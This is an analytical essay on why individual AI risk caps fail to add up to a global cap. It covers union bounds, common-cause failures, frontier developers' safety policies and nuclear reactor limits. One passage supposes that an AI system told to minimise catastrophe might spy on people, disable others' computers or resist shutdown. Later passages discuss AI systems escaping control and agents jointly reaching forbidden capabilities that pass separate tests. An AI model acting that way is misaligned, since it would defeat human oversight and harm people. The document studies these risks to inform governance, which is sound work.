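# Why individual AI risk caps fail to compose into a global risk cap

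## What a risk cap is, and how individual caps add up

A risk cap is an upper limit on the probability that an activity ends in disaster. Regulators of nuclear power and aviation have used such limits for decades, usually stated as a very small probability per year of operation or per hour of flight. The idea is newer in AI. Since 2023, several companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, have published safety policies meant to keep the risks from their own models at a level they consider acceptable. These risks include cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological weapons, and AI systems that escape human control.

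Risk caps nearly always apply to a single thing, such as a reactor, an aircraft, a model or a company, but people bear the risk from all of them at once. Whether caps on individual parties also limit the total risk depends partly on arithmetic and partly on how one defines the risk that each party adds.

An *individual cap* is the highest probability of catastrophe that one system, deployment or developer may contribute in a stated period. A *global cap* is the highest probability allowed from all systems together in the same period. The total risk can exceed the global cap even when every party keeps to its individual cap.

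### Thresholds and units of account

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on acceptable estimated risk, where risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. In the paper's example, a company that releases a model might be accepting a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon by following the model's instructions. A risk threshold sets the largest acceptable increase in advance.

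Most AI policy sets thresholds on compute or capability instead of risk. A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. A capability threshold is based on what the model can do. Risk is what people care about, but nobody can yet estimate it well for AI, because there are few past incidents to learn from and the relevant knowledge is split between companies and governments. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help set their capability thresholds, and base decisions primarily on capabilities.

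An individual cap is a risk threshold that has an owner and fixes the severity at "catastrophe". The definition of catastrophe is a choice. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) summarises California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act as drawing the line at more than 50 people killed or badly hurt, or at losses above $1 billion. The line could be much higher without changing the arithmetic. The acceptable probability is also a choice, and it varies enormously. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of accidents that kill 1,000 people ranges from one in a million per year to one in a hundred billion, depending on the industry and the country.

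AI companies have mostly not made that choice in numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no provider that expressed its risk tolerance as a product of severity and probability. xAI, for instance, quantified the severity of misuse (more than one hundred deaths or over a billion dollars in damage from certain attacks). The cap of 0.1% a year per developer in the example below is therefore hypothetical.

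The *unit of account* is what a cap is counted per: an action, a model, a developer, a reactor-year, a flight-hour. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a member of the public's risk of death is unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. We can't compare the aviation figure with the nuclear ones, or turn any of them into a total, without knowing how many hours people fly or how many plants are running. Likewise, the total risk allowed by a cap of one in a billion per AI action depends on the number of actions. A service that takes ten million actions a day takes 3.65 billion a year. If each action independently carried the maximum allowed risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe within the year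 would be about 97%.

The length of the time window also affects which harms a cap counts. Koessler and colleagues note that a twelve-month window would fit the business cycle, but that developing a biological weapon may take several years, so the resulting harm would fall outside the window. A cap can therefore appear to be met every year because the harm it should count occurs too late to be included in any year's total.

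### Why a limit and not a goal

A cap can bind a company. A designer can also write one into an AI system's objective, and the case for doing this in an advanced system is fairly simple.

A system told to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible, rather than to keep the risk below a cap, would always have some risk left to reduce, because the probability of catastrophe never reaches zero. A capable system could reduce it further by drastic means, such as spying on everyone who might build a weapon, disabling other people's computers, or resisting shutdown because the world would be slightly riskier without the system. A goal that leaves catastrophe out, such as maximising a firm's revenue, has the opposite problem because it doesn't penalise dangerous shortcuts. Subtracting a penalty for risk from the task score combines the two goals, but a large enough gain on the task can then outweigh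 any amount of risk.

A limit avoids these results, at least on paper. The system chooses a plan *a* so as to

maximise U(a), subject to P(catastrophe caused by the system | a) ≤ r,

where U(a) measures how well the plan does the task and r is the individual cap. Once the probability is below r, the system has no reason to push it lower, and so no reason to take control of things outside its task. If it finds no useful plan under the limit, it can usually comply by doing nothing. ("Usually", because a system that already runs a power grid may cause harm by stopping.)

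This approach has drawbacks. The probability in the formula is an estimate, perhaps made by the system itself, and a dangerous plan can pass if that estimate is too low. The formula also gives no credit for staying far below the limit, so if a slightly riskier plan does the task slightly better, the best permitted plan will tend to have a risk at or very near r. Competition pushes companies toward their limits in a similar way, and Koessler and colleagues add that a threshold gives companies an incentive to produce artificially low risk estimates. It is therefore prudent to assume that each party uses its whole cap, and then to ask how much total risk many full caps allow.

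### The union bound

Suppose there are n parties, and let A₁ be the event that party 1 causes a catastrophe during the year, A₂ the same for party 2, and so on. Each event has a probability of at most r. The *union bound* is the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities, however they are related:

P(A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₙ) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(Aₙ) ≤ n × r.

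Adding the parties' separate failure probabilities double-counts outcomes in which two parties fail and triple-counts those in which three fail. The sum is therefore at least as large as the probability that at least one party fails. So if n parties each cap their risk at r, and n × r ≤ R, a global cap of R holds whether or not the parties' failures are independent.

Safety regulators already use this kind of sum. According to Koessler and colleagues, US rules for rocket launches used to limit the risks from explosive debris, toxic release and blast overpressure to 30 in a million each. The regulator later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, close to the old sum of 90.

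Now take ten AI developers, each with a cap of 0.1% a year, each using all of it.

- If every failure comes from one shared cause, so that either all ten fail or none does, the chance of at least one failure is 0.1%.
- If the failures are independent, it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or 0.996%.
- If no two failures ever happen in the same year, it is exactly 1%, the union bound.

The combined risk stays within a global cap of 1% a year in all these cases. It stays within a cap of 0.5% only if the failures overlap heavily, and society cannot tell from the individual caps whether they do.

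If ten developers' risks are independent and their caps stay the same for ten years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%. An official who approves 0.1% per developer per year as negligible has therefore accepted close to a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe per decade from the industry.

The guarantee also depends on the number of developers, n, which an individual cap does not control. With r at 0.1% and R at 1%, an eleventh developer removes the guarantee even if all eleven comply. The guarantee can also fail if the cap applies to each model, because a company that releases five models a year at 0.1% each has an allowance of 0.5%. Keeping R fixed requires either setting r at R/n and lowering it whenever n grows, or keeping new developers out. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) describes a developer's risk tolerance as a budget that it may divide among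 capabilities. A budget for the whole industry would need an authority to divide it among developers.

Expected harm is easier to add up than probability. For each route of attack, Anterola and colleagues multiply the yearly number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success. They subtract the harm expected from that route without AI, then sum the differences. Expected values add exactly, even when the risks are dependent, so a regulator could total them across developers. But the total doesn't show how likely the largest losses are. Suppose each of ten developers has a 0.1% yearly chance of an accident that kills 10,000 people. Expected deaths are 100 a year whether or not the accidents coincide. If they never coincide, there is a 1% yearly chance of losing 10,000 people. If they always coincide and the deaths add, there is a 0.1% yearly chance of losing 100,000. The difference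 matters to anyone who is particularly concerned about the worst outcomes or about whether society could recover.

### Correlation lowers one total and raises another

In the example of the ten developers, shared causes lowered the chance of at least one failure from nearly 1% to 0.1%. This reduces the risk of catastrophe only if a single failure is enough to cause one.

Engineers distinguish series systems, which fail if any part fails, from parallel systems, which fail only if every part fails. TU Delft's *System Reliability*, a textbook chapter for civil engineers, illustrates both with flood defences. A ring of dikes around a town is a series system, since a breach in any segment lets the water in. Adding a second ring inside the first makes the two rings a parallel system. Positive dependence, where one failure makes another more likely, lowers the failure probability of the series system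 and raises that of the parallel one.

Huseby and Dahl, in *STK3405*, a lecture course at the University of Oslo, prove this for what mathematicians call associated variables. Write T₁, …, Tₙ for the states of the parts, with 1 for working and 0 for failed. The variables are associated if any two yes-or-no functions of them that never switch from yes to no as parts improve have a covariance of zero or more. Roughly, good news about some of the parts is never bad news about others. Then

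E[T₁ × … × Tₙ] ≥ E[T₁] × … × E[Tₙ].

The product on the left equals 1 only if every part works, so the chance that all the parts work is at least as high as a calculation that assumes independence would give. Applying the same inequality to the failures gives the parallel case. Most real systems are neither purely series nor purely parallel. Huseby and Dahl conclude that for these systems, one cannot say in general whether wrongly assuming independence overestimates or underestimates reliability.

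Whether AI is a series or a parallel system depends on the catastrophe. If one stolen model is enough for an attack that kills millions, the world is a series system. If society can contain one or two failures but not several at once, perhaps because it relies on the remaining AI systems to detect and stop the rogue ones, the world is closer to a parallel system.

Suppose again that ten systems each have a 1% chance of failing in a year, and that catastrophe requires at least three to fail. If the failures are independent, the chance that exactly three systems fail is 120 × 0.01³ × 0.99⁷, where 120 is the number of ways to pick three systems out of ten. Adding the small chances of four or more failures gives an annual risk of catastrophe of about 0.011%, or roughly one in 8,800.

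Next, let a little of the risk have a *common cause*, one event or flaw that makes several systems fail together. The standard way to do this is the beta-factor model, which, according to Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975 and which is perhaps the most commonly used approach across industries. It splits the failure rate λ of each part in two:

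λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ.

The fraction β is the share of a part's failures that come from the common cause, which the model assumes fails every part at once. If β is one tenth, each system has a 0.9% chance of failing by itself, and the common cause has a 0.1% chance of making all ten fail. The chance that three or more fail by themselves is about 0.008%. Including the common cause raises the chance of three or more failures to about 0.11%, nearly ten times the figure for independent systems, and the common cause accounts for more than nine tenths of that total. An inspector who examines one system at a time finds a 1% failure probability with or without the common cause.

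| How the ten failures are related (each system at 1%) | At least one fails | At least three fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 9.6% | 0.011% |
| One tenth of each system's risk from a common cause | 8.7% | 0.11% |
| All risk from one common cause | 1% | 1% |
| Highest value that any dependence allows | 10% | 3.3% |

The last row comes from a bound like the one for single failures. The expected number of failures is 10 × 1%, or 0.1 a year, however the failures depend on one another. If failures came only in groups of three, the probability of such a group would be at most 0.1 ÷ 3, or 3.3%. The same ten individual caps are therefore compatible with a total of 3.3%, 0.011%, or zero, so limits on single systems cannot fix the total. They give a ceiling if n is known, but the ceiling may be hundreds of times the true figure, and a society that insists on it may forbid a good deal of harmless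 activity. If it relies instead on the figure for independent failures, it is trusting an assumption that no test of a single system can check.

A β of one tenth is at the top of the range for industrial hardware. Rausand and Lundteigen describe a 37-question checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, that gives values between 1% and 10% for sensors and final elements such as valves, and between 0.5% and 5% for the logic units that connect them. None of these values comes from AI, and they rest on scores that critics have called somewhat arbitrary, as Rausand and Lundteigen report. Their list of coupling factors, the features that expose several items to the same cause, carries over to AI more safely: the same design, software, procedures, staff and environment.

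The model is also crude because it leaves out partial failures, such as a flaw that might affect four AI systems out of ten. More elaborate models cover these cases. But even the crude model shows that extra copies protect against separate failures and not against a cause that reaches every copy. Rausand and Lundteigen compare a pair of channels, of which one must work, with a set of three, of which two must work, and the common-cause term is identical in both.

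### Harm that no single system causes alone

So far every catastrophe has had at least one owner: some system failed, and its failure was on its own account. The union bound needs this. If C is the event of a catastrophe and I is the event of a catastrophe that arises only from the interaction of several systems, none of which would have caused it alone, then the correct statement is

P(C) ≤ P(A₁) + … + P(Aₙ) + P(I),

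and the individual caps do not limit the last term at all.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a minimal example. One agent has capability u₁, another has u₂, and a forbidden capability f becomes available only to someone who has both. Neither agent can reach f alone, so each passes any test run on it individually, but together they can reach it. Spera acknowledges that this phenomenon was already known in logic and in computer security, where attackers have long combined harmless permissions into harmful ones. Spera also examined 900 task records from two public benchmarks for tool-using AI and found that 42.6% contained at least one step that needed several capabilities jointly. This suggests that the structure is common in ordinary work, but it is not an estimate of how often the joint result is dangerous. Spera works for a company and has a provisional patent on the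 proposed method of checking.

*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper on language models that deliberate in sequence or pool their answers, makes a broader version of the claim. It reports two effects that are not properties of any one model: the result changed greatly with the order in which the models took part, and early judgements spread through the group whether or not they were correct.

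Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, raised this point against version 1.0 of a policy published by the AI company Anthropic, which has since replaced that version. Version 1.0 counted only devastation "directly caused by an AI model" that would not have occurred without the model. Kasirzadeh objected that a family of models, each below the catastrophic threshold, might collectively exceed it. An attacker might combine several models that are individually safe, or widespread automation might do cumulative damage even though no single system poses a catastrophic threat. Her further example, an arms race between states set off by advanced AI, is even harder to attribute to anyone.

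A better rule for assigning harm does not always fix this. Koessler and colleagues start from the but-for test in law, under which a model is responsible for a harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. The test works for Spera's two agents. Removing either agent puts the forbidden capability out of reach, so both are responsible, and counting the harm twice errs on the safe side, though the assessor does have to examine each agent together with the other. But suppose two models can each give an attacker everything needed for the same attack. If either were removed, the attacker would use the other, so neither made a difference by the but-for test, and both developers may report a contribution of zero. Marginal risk is the difference in total risk between a world with the system and a stated baseline without it, and it can have the same problem if the baseline includes the competitor's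 model.

A stricter rule would count every catastrophe against each party whose system played any part in it. That closes both gaps, and the union bound again covers every AI catastrophe. But a developer's risk figure would then depend on what everyone else's systems do, which the developer can neither observe nor control. The rule would also count a huge number of cases in which the system's part was trivial, so Koessler and colleagues consider narrower rules, such as counting only harm that stems directly from the development, deployment or use of the AI. Narrower rules leave more harm that is not counted against anyone.

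### Number, dependence and attribution

Individual caps can thus fail to compose for different reasons, and the remedies differ.

The simplest reason individual caps fail to limit total risk is that there can be too many developers, even if each one measures its risk correctly, failures are independent and every harm has an owner. Anterola and colleagues report that Google DeepMind says its safety framework will mitigate risk effectively for society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. Similar protection may be necessary, but it does not create a global cap, since a hundred developers that each carry a 0.1% annual risk can together reach 10% a year. Lowering the total requires reducing either the risk per developer, r, or the number of developers, n.

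Dependence between systems changes the total risk even when r and n stay the same, and it makes lowering the caps less effective. If harm requires three independent systems to fail, halving every cap cuts the risk to about an eighth, because three small probabilities multiply, but if most of the risk comes from a common cause, halving every cap only halves it. Finding what the systems share and separating them may then take less effort than lowering the caps further.

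Attribution concerns which harms enter the sum. In insurance, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) makes a related distinction among three ways AI losses might accumulate: single points of failure, correlated losses from a shared outside trigger such as a court ruling that widens liability, and systemic risk from interactions among agents. The first two are forms of dependence. Interactions raise the additional question of whose loss it is, which stricter caps do not answer. If every cap were set to zero, the problems of number and dependence would disappear, since zeros add up to zero, but Spera's two agents would still pass their separate tests and reach the forbidden capability together.

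## AI developers' safety policies: limits on the risk one company adds

Anthropic and OpenAI use capability thresholds in their safety policies, and set out the protections a model needs once it crosses one. Neither policy states a maximum probability of catastrophe, but both still work a little like individual caps, because someone at each company has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Both companies let their competitors' behaviour influence that decision, which makes it hard to say what the policies imply for total risk.

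### What the policies limit

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: helping with biological and chemical weapons, helping with cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has a High threshold, where a model significantly increases an existing risk, and a Critical threshold, where it could create a new kind of threat. For instance, a model has High biological capability if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI may deploy a High model only once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model needs such safeguards even during development.

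OpenAI applies its framework to one deployment at a time, such as a new model, a new agent, or the release of an existing model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leaders make the final decision. The framework does not require anyone to add up the risk that remains after each deployment, so ten deployments could each pass with a small remaining risk without OpenAI having to compare the total with any limit.

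The framework dates from April 2025, and parts of it are now out of date. In August 2026, after a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and early signs that an upcoming model, Astra, had Critical cyber capability, OpenAI promised to revise the framework (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and another before release (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). But the April 2025 text still appears to be the latest published version.

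Anthropic assesses its models together. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect in July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all its public models, plus any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Anthropic (2026) says elsewhere that the reports quantify risk across all its deployed models. This helps with the problem of giving each model a separate risk allowance. But the policy sets no numerical limit on risk above which Anthropic must stop. It requires the company to analyse the risk that remains after its protections and explain whether the benefits justify it.

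Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Version 3.0 separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic expects to meet its industry recommendation, which calls for a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For AI that can automate AI research, it recommends protection against the best-resourced states and against a developer's own staff, including its chief executive. Anthropic says it cannot guarantee this level of safety alone.

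### What the companies compare their models with

Marginal risk depends on the baseline, and the companies use different ones. When OpenAI decides whether a model has High biological capability, it compares the help the model gives with the help available from 2021 tools. For help with novel weapons, Anthropic's example of a baseline is a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. Because these dates are fixed, a competitor's release cannot make a new model look less dangerous.

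For safeguards, however, OpenAI's baseline can change with the risk from other companies' deployments, which its Safety Advisory Group takes into account. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own safeguards in that area. It must first judge that doing so "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer, and share information to support that claim.

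Anthropic's policy requires a report if the company concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, but wants to go ahead partly because its own contribution is relatively small. The report must explain how Anthropic's models and protections compare with its competitors' and how the comparison affected the decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body, must both approve the report. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes these reports as a way for Anthropic to signal that it considers industry-level risk unacceptable. That signal would be useful to a government that wanted to act, but it does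 not oblige anyone to reduce the risk.

In October 2025, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues) counted thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks and found that at least six referred to risk relative to competitors, explicitly or implicitly: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Amazon's reference is rather indirect, since it compares its models with public research and "existing tools", which might not include other models. Meta's is much more direct. A Meta model reaches the critical threshold only if a particular threat scenario would not occur without that model. Read literally, this would let Meta discount a dangerous capability as soon as a competitor offered it too.

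Williams and colleagues also trace how the wording changed. In 2023, Anthropic would have loosened its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. By October 2024, it could do so if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had no such clause. Google DeepMind added one in February 2025, saying that its adoption of certain measures might depend on whether others adopted them. It removed that line in September, but the September text still lets the company reduce security for a model that is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security.

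### What the law limits

No current law appears to set a global cap either. California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act impose duties on each developer for its own models. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, also leaves each developer to judge whether the risks from its own models are acceptable. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules, but said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

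European law does not clearly forbid comparisons with competitors. According to Williams and colleagues, the code seems to let a developer take openly available models into account when choosing security measures. They find it less clear whether a developer may do the same for safety measures.

OpenAI has since called for shared standards. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, from late 2026, proposes limits on how far superintelligent AI may exceed human abilities, and proof of sufficient safeguards before any developer passes successive capability thresholds. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, notes that the proposal leaves open how to enforce the limits and what role governments might have. Even if enforced, the capability limits would apply to each developer separately. They would reduce the advantage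 of being careless but would not cap total risk, since the number of developers at the limit could still grow.

### The case for looking at competitors

The companies have a reasonable argument for these clauses. If an attacker can already get everything they need from a badly protected model, strong safeguards on a similar model may do little except inconvenience legitimate users. OpenAI says a less careful developer could limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce risk. Marginal risk is also easier to measure than absolute risk. Williams and colleagues call considering marginal risk a generally sensible approach, but they object to using a competitor's model as the baseline.

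Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others went on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

Comparisons with competitors can also make a company more careful. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead in developing AI that can automate AI research, it promises to delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it promises to match or exceed their level of protection, again delaying if necessary. Neither promise applies to a close race in which at least one competitor is careless or secretive. Anthropic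 says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but its policy sets no firm limit for a close race with a careless competitor, where one would matter most.

### Three judgements a company has to get right

Williams and colleagues argue that before a company can lower its safeguards without raising total risk, it has to establish that the competitor's model is as dangerous as the company thinks, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that its own change will make little difference.

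Companies find even their own models hard to assess. In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. For a competitor's model, a company may have to rely on published test results, which might exaggerate the model's abilities or come from tests that are not comparable. If the company overestimates the competitor's model, it may lower its own safeguards in response to a danger that does not exist, and create that danger by doing so.

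A common measure of capability would help. OpenAI has suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. But InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges perplexity values are hard to compare between companies. The values also do not reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own values, but outsiders cannot verify them.

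Safeguards are even harder to compare, because companies keep some of them secret and because different methods can protect equally well. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to evaluate their own safeguards, let alone anyone else's. OpenAI says it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. If so, it should rarely be able to "rigorously confirm" that a competitor's safeguards are weaker, and its clause, read strictly, would almost never let it lower its own.

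The remaining judgement is about the effect on total risk. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues identify three conditions under which lowering one's safeguards to a competitor's level would leave the total unchanged, assuming that the two models are equally capable:

- Attackers know about the competitor's dangerous model. They may not, and might use a better-known model instead.
- Attackers can easily switch to it. This is probably true in most cases, but an open model that the attacker has to run themselves may be harder to use than a commercial service.
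- Having both models gives an attacker no extra help. Williams and colleagues consider this unlikely, because models have different strengths that an attacker could combine.

The argument is weaker still for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second chatbot with the same flaw increases the harm by exposing more people to it. The argument is probably weakest for loss of control. In an example from Williams and colleagues, one risky model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, and a second one could double that chance. Several escaped systems might also exchange code or make each other's behaviour worse.

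OpenAI's clause applies to every capability the company tracks, including the ability to speed up AI research, which OpenAI itself connects with the risk of losing control of AI. The reasoning behind the clause works for a well-informed attacker who needs only one model, but not for a model that might cause a catastrophe without any attacker.

### How standards could erode

Even perfect assessments might not prevent a gradual decline. One of the two ways Williams and colleagues say it could happen is a race to the bottom, in which one careless company lowers the baseline and the others quickly follow to avoid a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the other developer would slow this down, but perhaps not by much. If a competitor's safeguards stop half of all dangerous requests, OpenAI could keep that promise with safeguards that stop slightly more than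 half. It would then have to rely on its own judgement that the overall risk had not meaningfully increased.

The limits can also fail more slowly, when each company makes changes that each add only a little risk and nobody adds up the total. Suppose ten companies each make four such changes a year, and each change raises the annual probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. After a year, the probability has risen by as much as four points, although every company can truthfully say that none of its decisions made much difference. A company can also divide one large change into several small ones. To prevent this, a rule against "meaningful" increases must measure them from a fixed starting point, and neither OpenAI's clause nor the one that Williams and colleagues quote from Anthropic's 2025 policy provides one.

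Other industries do use marginal risk, but usually with a different baseline. European transport regulators, for example, have a principle that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. This holds newcomers to good current practice rather than to the standard of the weakest competitor. Williams and colleagues find the closest precedent for the AI companies' reasoning in virus research, where one more laboratory may add relatively little risk if many already work with the same virus. But unlike frontier AI companies, those laboratories operate under strict regulation.

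### How much of the risk belongs to each developer

Critics of marginal risk also argue that the increases allowed to each developer add up. If N developers may each increase the risk by a certain amount every month, the total can grow by N times that amount. There are only about three to ten frontier developers, so each one's share should be at least about a tenth of the total. If the total risk is far too high, a tenth of it is probably too high as well.

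An AI catastrophe may be overdetermined, meaning that any one of several developers would be enough to cause it. In that case, removing one of N developers reduces the total risk by much less than 1/N.

For example, suppose three developers are trying to build an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone. Each has an independent 80% chance of succeeding and a 90% chance of misaligning its system, meaning the system pursues goals its developer did not intend. If the first such system is misaligned, everyone dies, and if it is aligned, it prevents any later system from doing harm. The chance that at least one developer succeeds is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, so the total risk is 0.992 × 0.9, or 89.28%. With two developers, it would be 0.96 × 0.9, or 86.4%. Removing one of the three therefore lowers the risk by only 2.88 percentage points.

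| Number of developers | Total risk | Reduction if one leaves | Equal share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72 points | 72 points |
| 2 | 86.4% | 14.4 points | 43.2 points |
| 3 | 89.28% | 2.88 points | 29.76 points |

So the multiplication argument is wrong about marginal risk in this example. A third of the total is almost 30 points, about ten times any one developer's marginal contribution. The argument is much more accurate when risks are small and independent. If each of three developers had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total would be 2.97%, and removing one would lower it by 0.98 points, almost exactly a third.

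But overdetermination makes marginal risk a worse basis for a cap. In the example with large risks, the three marginal contributions add up to 8.64 points, which leaves more than 80 points of risk not attributed to any developer. Each developer could comply with a three-point cap on its marginal risk while together they left humanity with about a one-in-ten chance of survival. The union bound does not limit the total here, because it applies to the probability that each developer causes a catastrophe, not to how much the total risk would fall if that developer left.

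Courts have faced a similar problem with asbestos. Williams and colleagues describe a miner who works at five asbestos mines during his career, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each company could say that he would have become ill even without the exposure at its mine. In some jurisdictions, courts would still hold every company liable.

The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, is a way to divide a total among parties without leaving any of it over. Imagine that the developers enter the world one at a time, and record how much each one adds to the risk when it enters. Then average over all possible orders of entry:

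Shapley value of developer i = average of [v(S and i) − v(S)] over all orders,

where S is the group of developers that entered before i, and v is the total risk when only the developers in brackets exist. Three developers can enter in six orders, and each of them comes first in two, second in two and last in two. A developer adds 72 points if it enters first, 14.4 if second and 2.88 if last. The average is 29.76 points, and the three shares add up to 89.28.

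A regulator could use Shapley values to set a risk budget. If each of n developers has a value of at most R/n, the total risk is at most R. But the regulator would have to lower the cap with each new entrant, as with any other individual cap. Under a fixed cap of 30 points per developer, two developers with shares of 43.2 points each would break the rule. If a third entered, all three would comply, although the total risk would have gone up. The regulator would also need to estimate the risk for every possible combination of developers. With ten developers, there are 1,024 combinations, counting the case with none.

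The Shapley value also doesn't measure what would happen if a developer stopped. Suppose one of the three is more careful and has only a 50% chance of misaligning its system, and each is equally likely to finish first. The total risk is then about 76.1%. If the careful developer left, it would rise to 86.4%, so its presence lowers the risk by about ten points. Anthropic worries about this kind of situation. The careful developer's Shapley value is still positive, because it would add a lot of risk if there were no other developers. Its value is 8.3 points, compared with 33.9 for each of the others. If it can only decide for itself, it should stay, based on its marginal effect. If all three could agree to stop, the risk would fall to zero.

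A developer that considers itself careful may also be wrong. Williams and colleagues warn that companies may overestimate their own safety measures and underestimate their competitors', especially under commercial pressure. Suppose all three developers have a 90% chance of misaligning their systems, but each believes its own chance is 50%. Each would calculate that its presence lowers the total risk by about ten percentage points, so all three would continue, and the total risk would be 89.28%.

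## Nuclear reactors: limits per reactor and accidents at several reactors at once

Most nuclear operators work under numerical standards for accident risk, and a public authority can shut them down. But most of these standards apply to one reactor at a time, and until 2011 most analysts also estimated the risk of each reactor as if it stood alone.

### How regulators express the limits

Engineers estimate a reactor's risk through probabilistic safety assessment. They list the events that could start an accident, such as a power cut or an earthquake, work out which further failures would make it worse, and add up the frequencies of all the combinations. The most common result is the core damage frequency, the chance per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year) of an accident that damages the core. Core damage doesn't always harm the public, because the containment building may hold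 the radioactive material in, so many regulators also set a stricter limit for large releases.

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) bases its safety goals on the risk to people who live near a plant. Under its 1986 policy, their risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents, and their risk of fatal cancer from running the plant should not exceed 0.1% of their risk from all other causes. *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) puts these goals at about one in two million a year for prompt deaths within a mile of the plant, and one in 500,000 a year for cancer deaths within ten miles. For everyday decisions the NRC mostly uses simpler substitute measures, including a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, which is an objective rather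 than a legal limit. The NRC's advisers proposed in 1998 to make it a fundamental goal, but the safety goals described in NRC (2000) still dealt only with life and health.

Gordon and colleagues surveyed more than twenty national organisations. Many countries use 1 in 10,000 for existing reactors and 1 in 100,000 for new ones, while regulators in Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden set no numbers.

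The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses two levels for each risk. Risk above the upper level is unacceptable, and inspectors do not normally press for improvements below the lower one. Koessler and colleagues present the British limits on individual risk as limits per plant-year, but Gordon and colleagues, whose lead author works at ONR, list them as limits for the whole site. The limit on accidents that kill 100 or more people also applies to the whole site. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation, keeps these figures but gives them no legal status. Operators' legal duty is to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, even below the upper level, which gives them a reason to improve that a simple cap does not.

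| Country | Standard | Unit of account |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Core damage: 1 in 10,000 a year | Reactor |
| South Korea | Early death of a member of the public: 1 in 2 million a year | Reactor |
| United Kingdom | Accident killing 100 or more: unacceptable above 1 in 100,000 a year | Site |
| South Africa | Average risk of death per person: 1 in 100 million a year | Site |

The South African figure comes from Kim (2018), in *A Review on the Safety Goal for Multi-Units of Nuclear Power Plants*.

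### From one reactor to the world's reactors

About 440 power reactors operate worldwide. If each had a core damage frequency of exactly 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected number of damaged cores would be

440 × 0.0001 = 0.044 a year,

or one about every 23 years. If the reactors failed independently, the chance of at least one damaged core in 40 years would be 83%. At 1 in 100,000, the figure common for new reactors, the world could expect one damaged core every 227 years.

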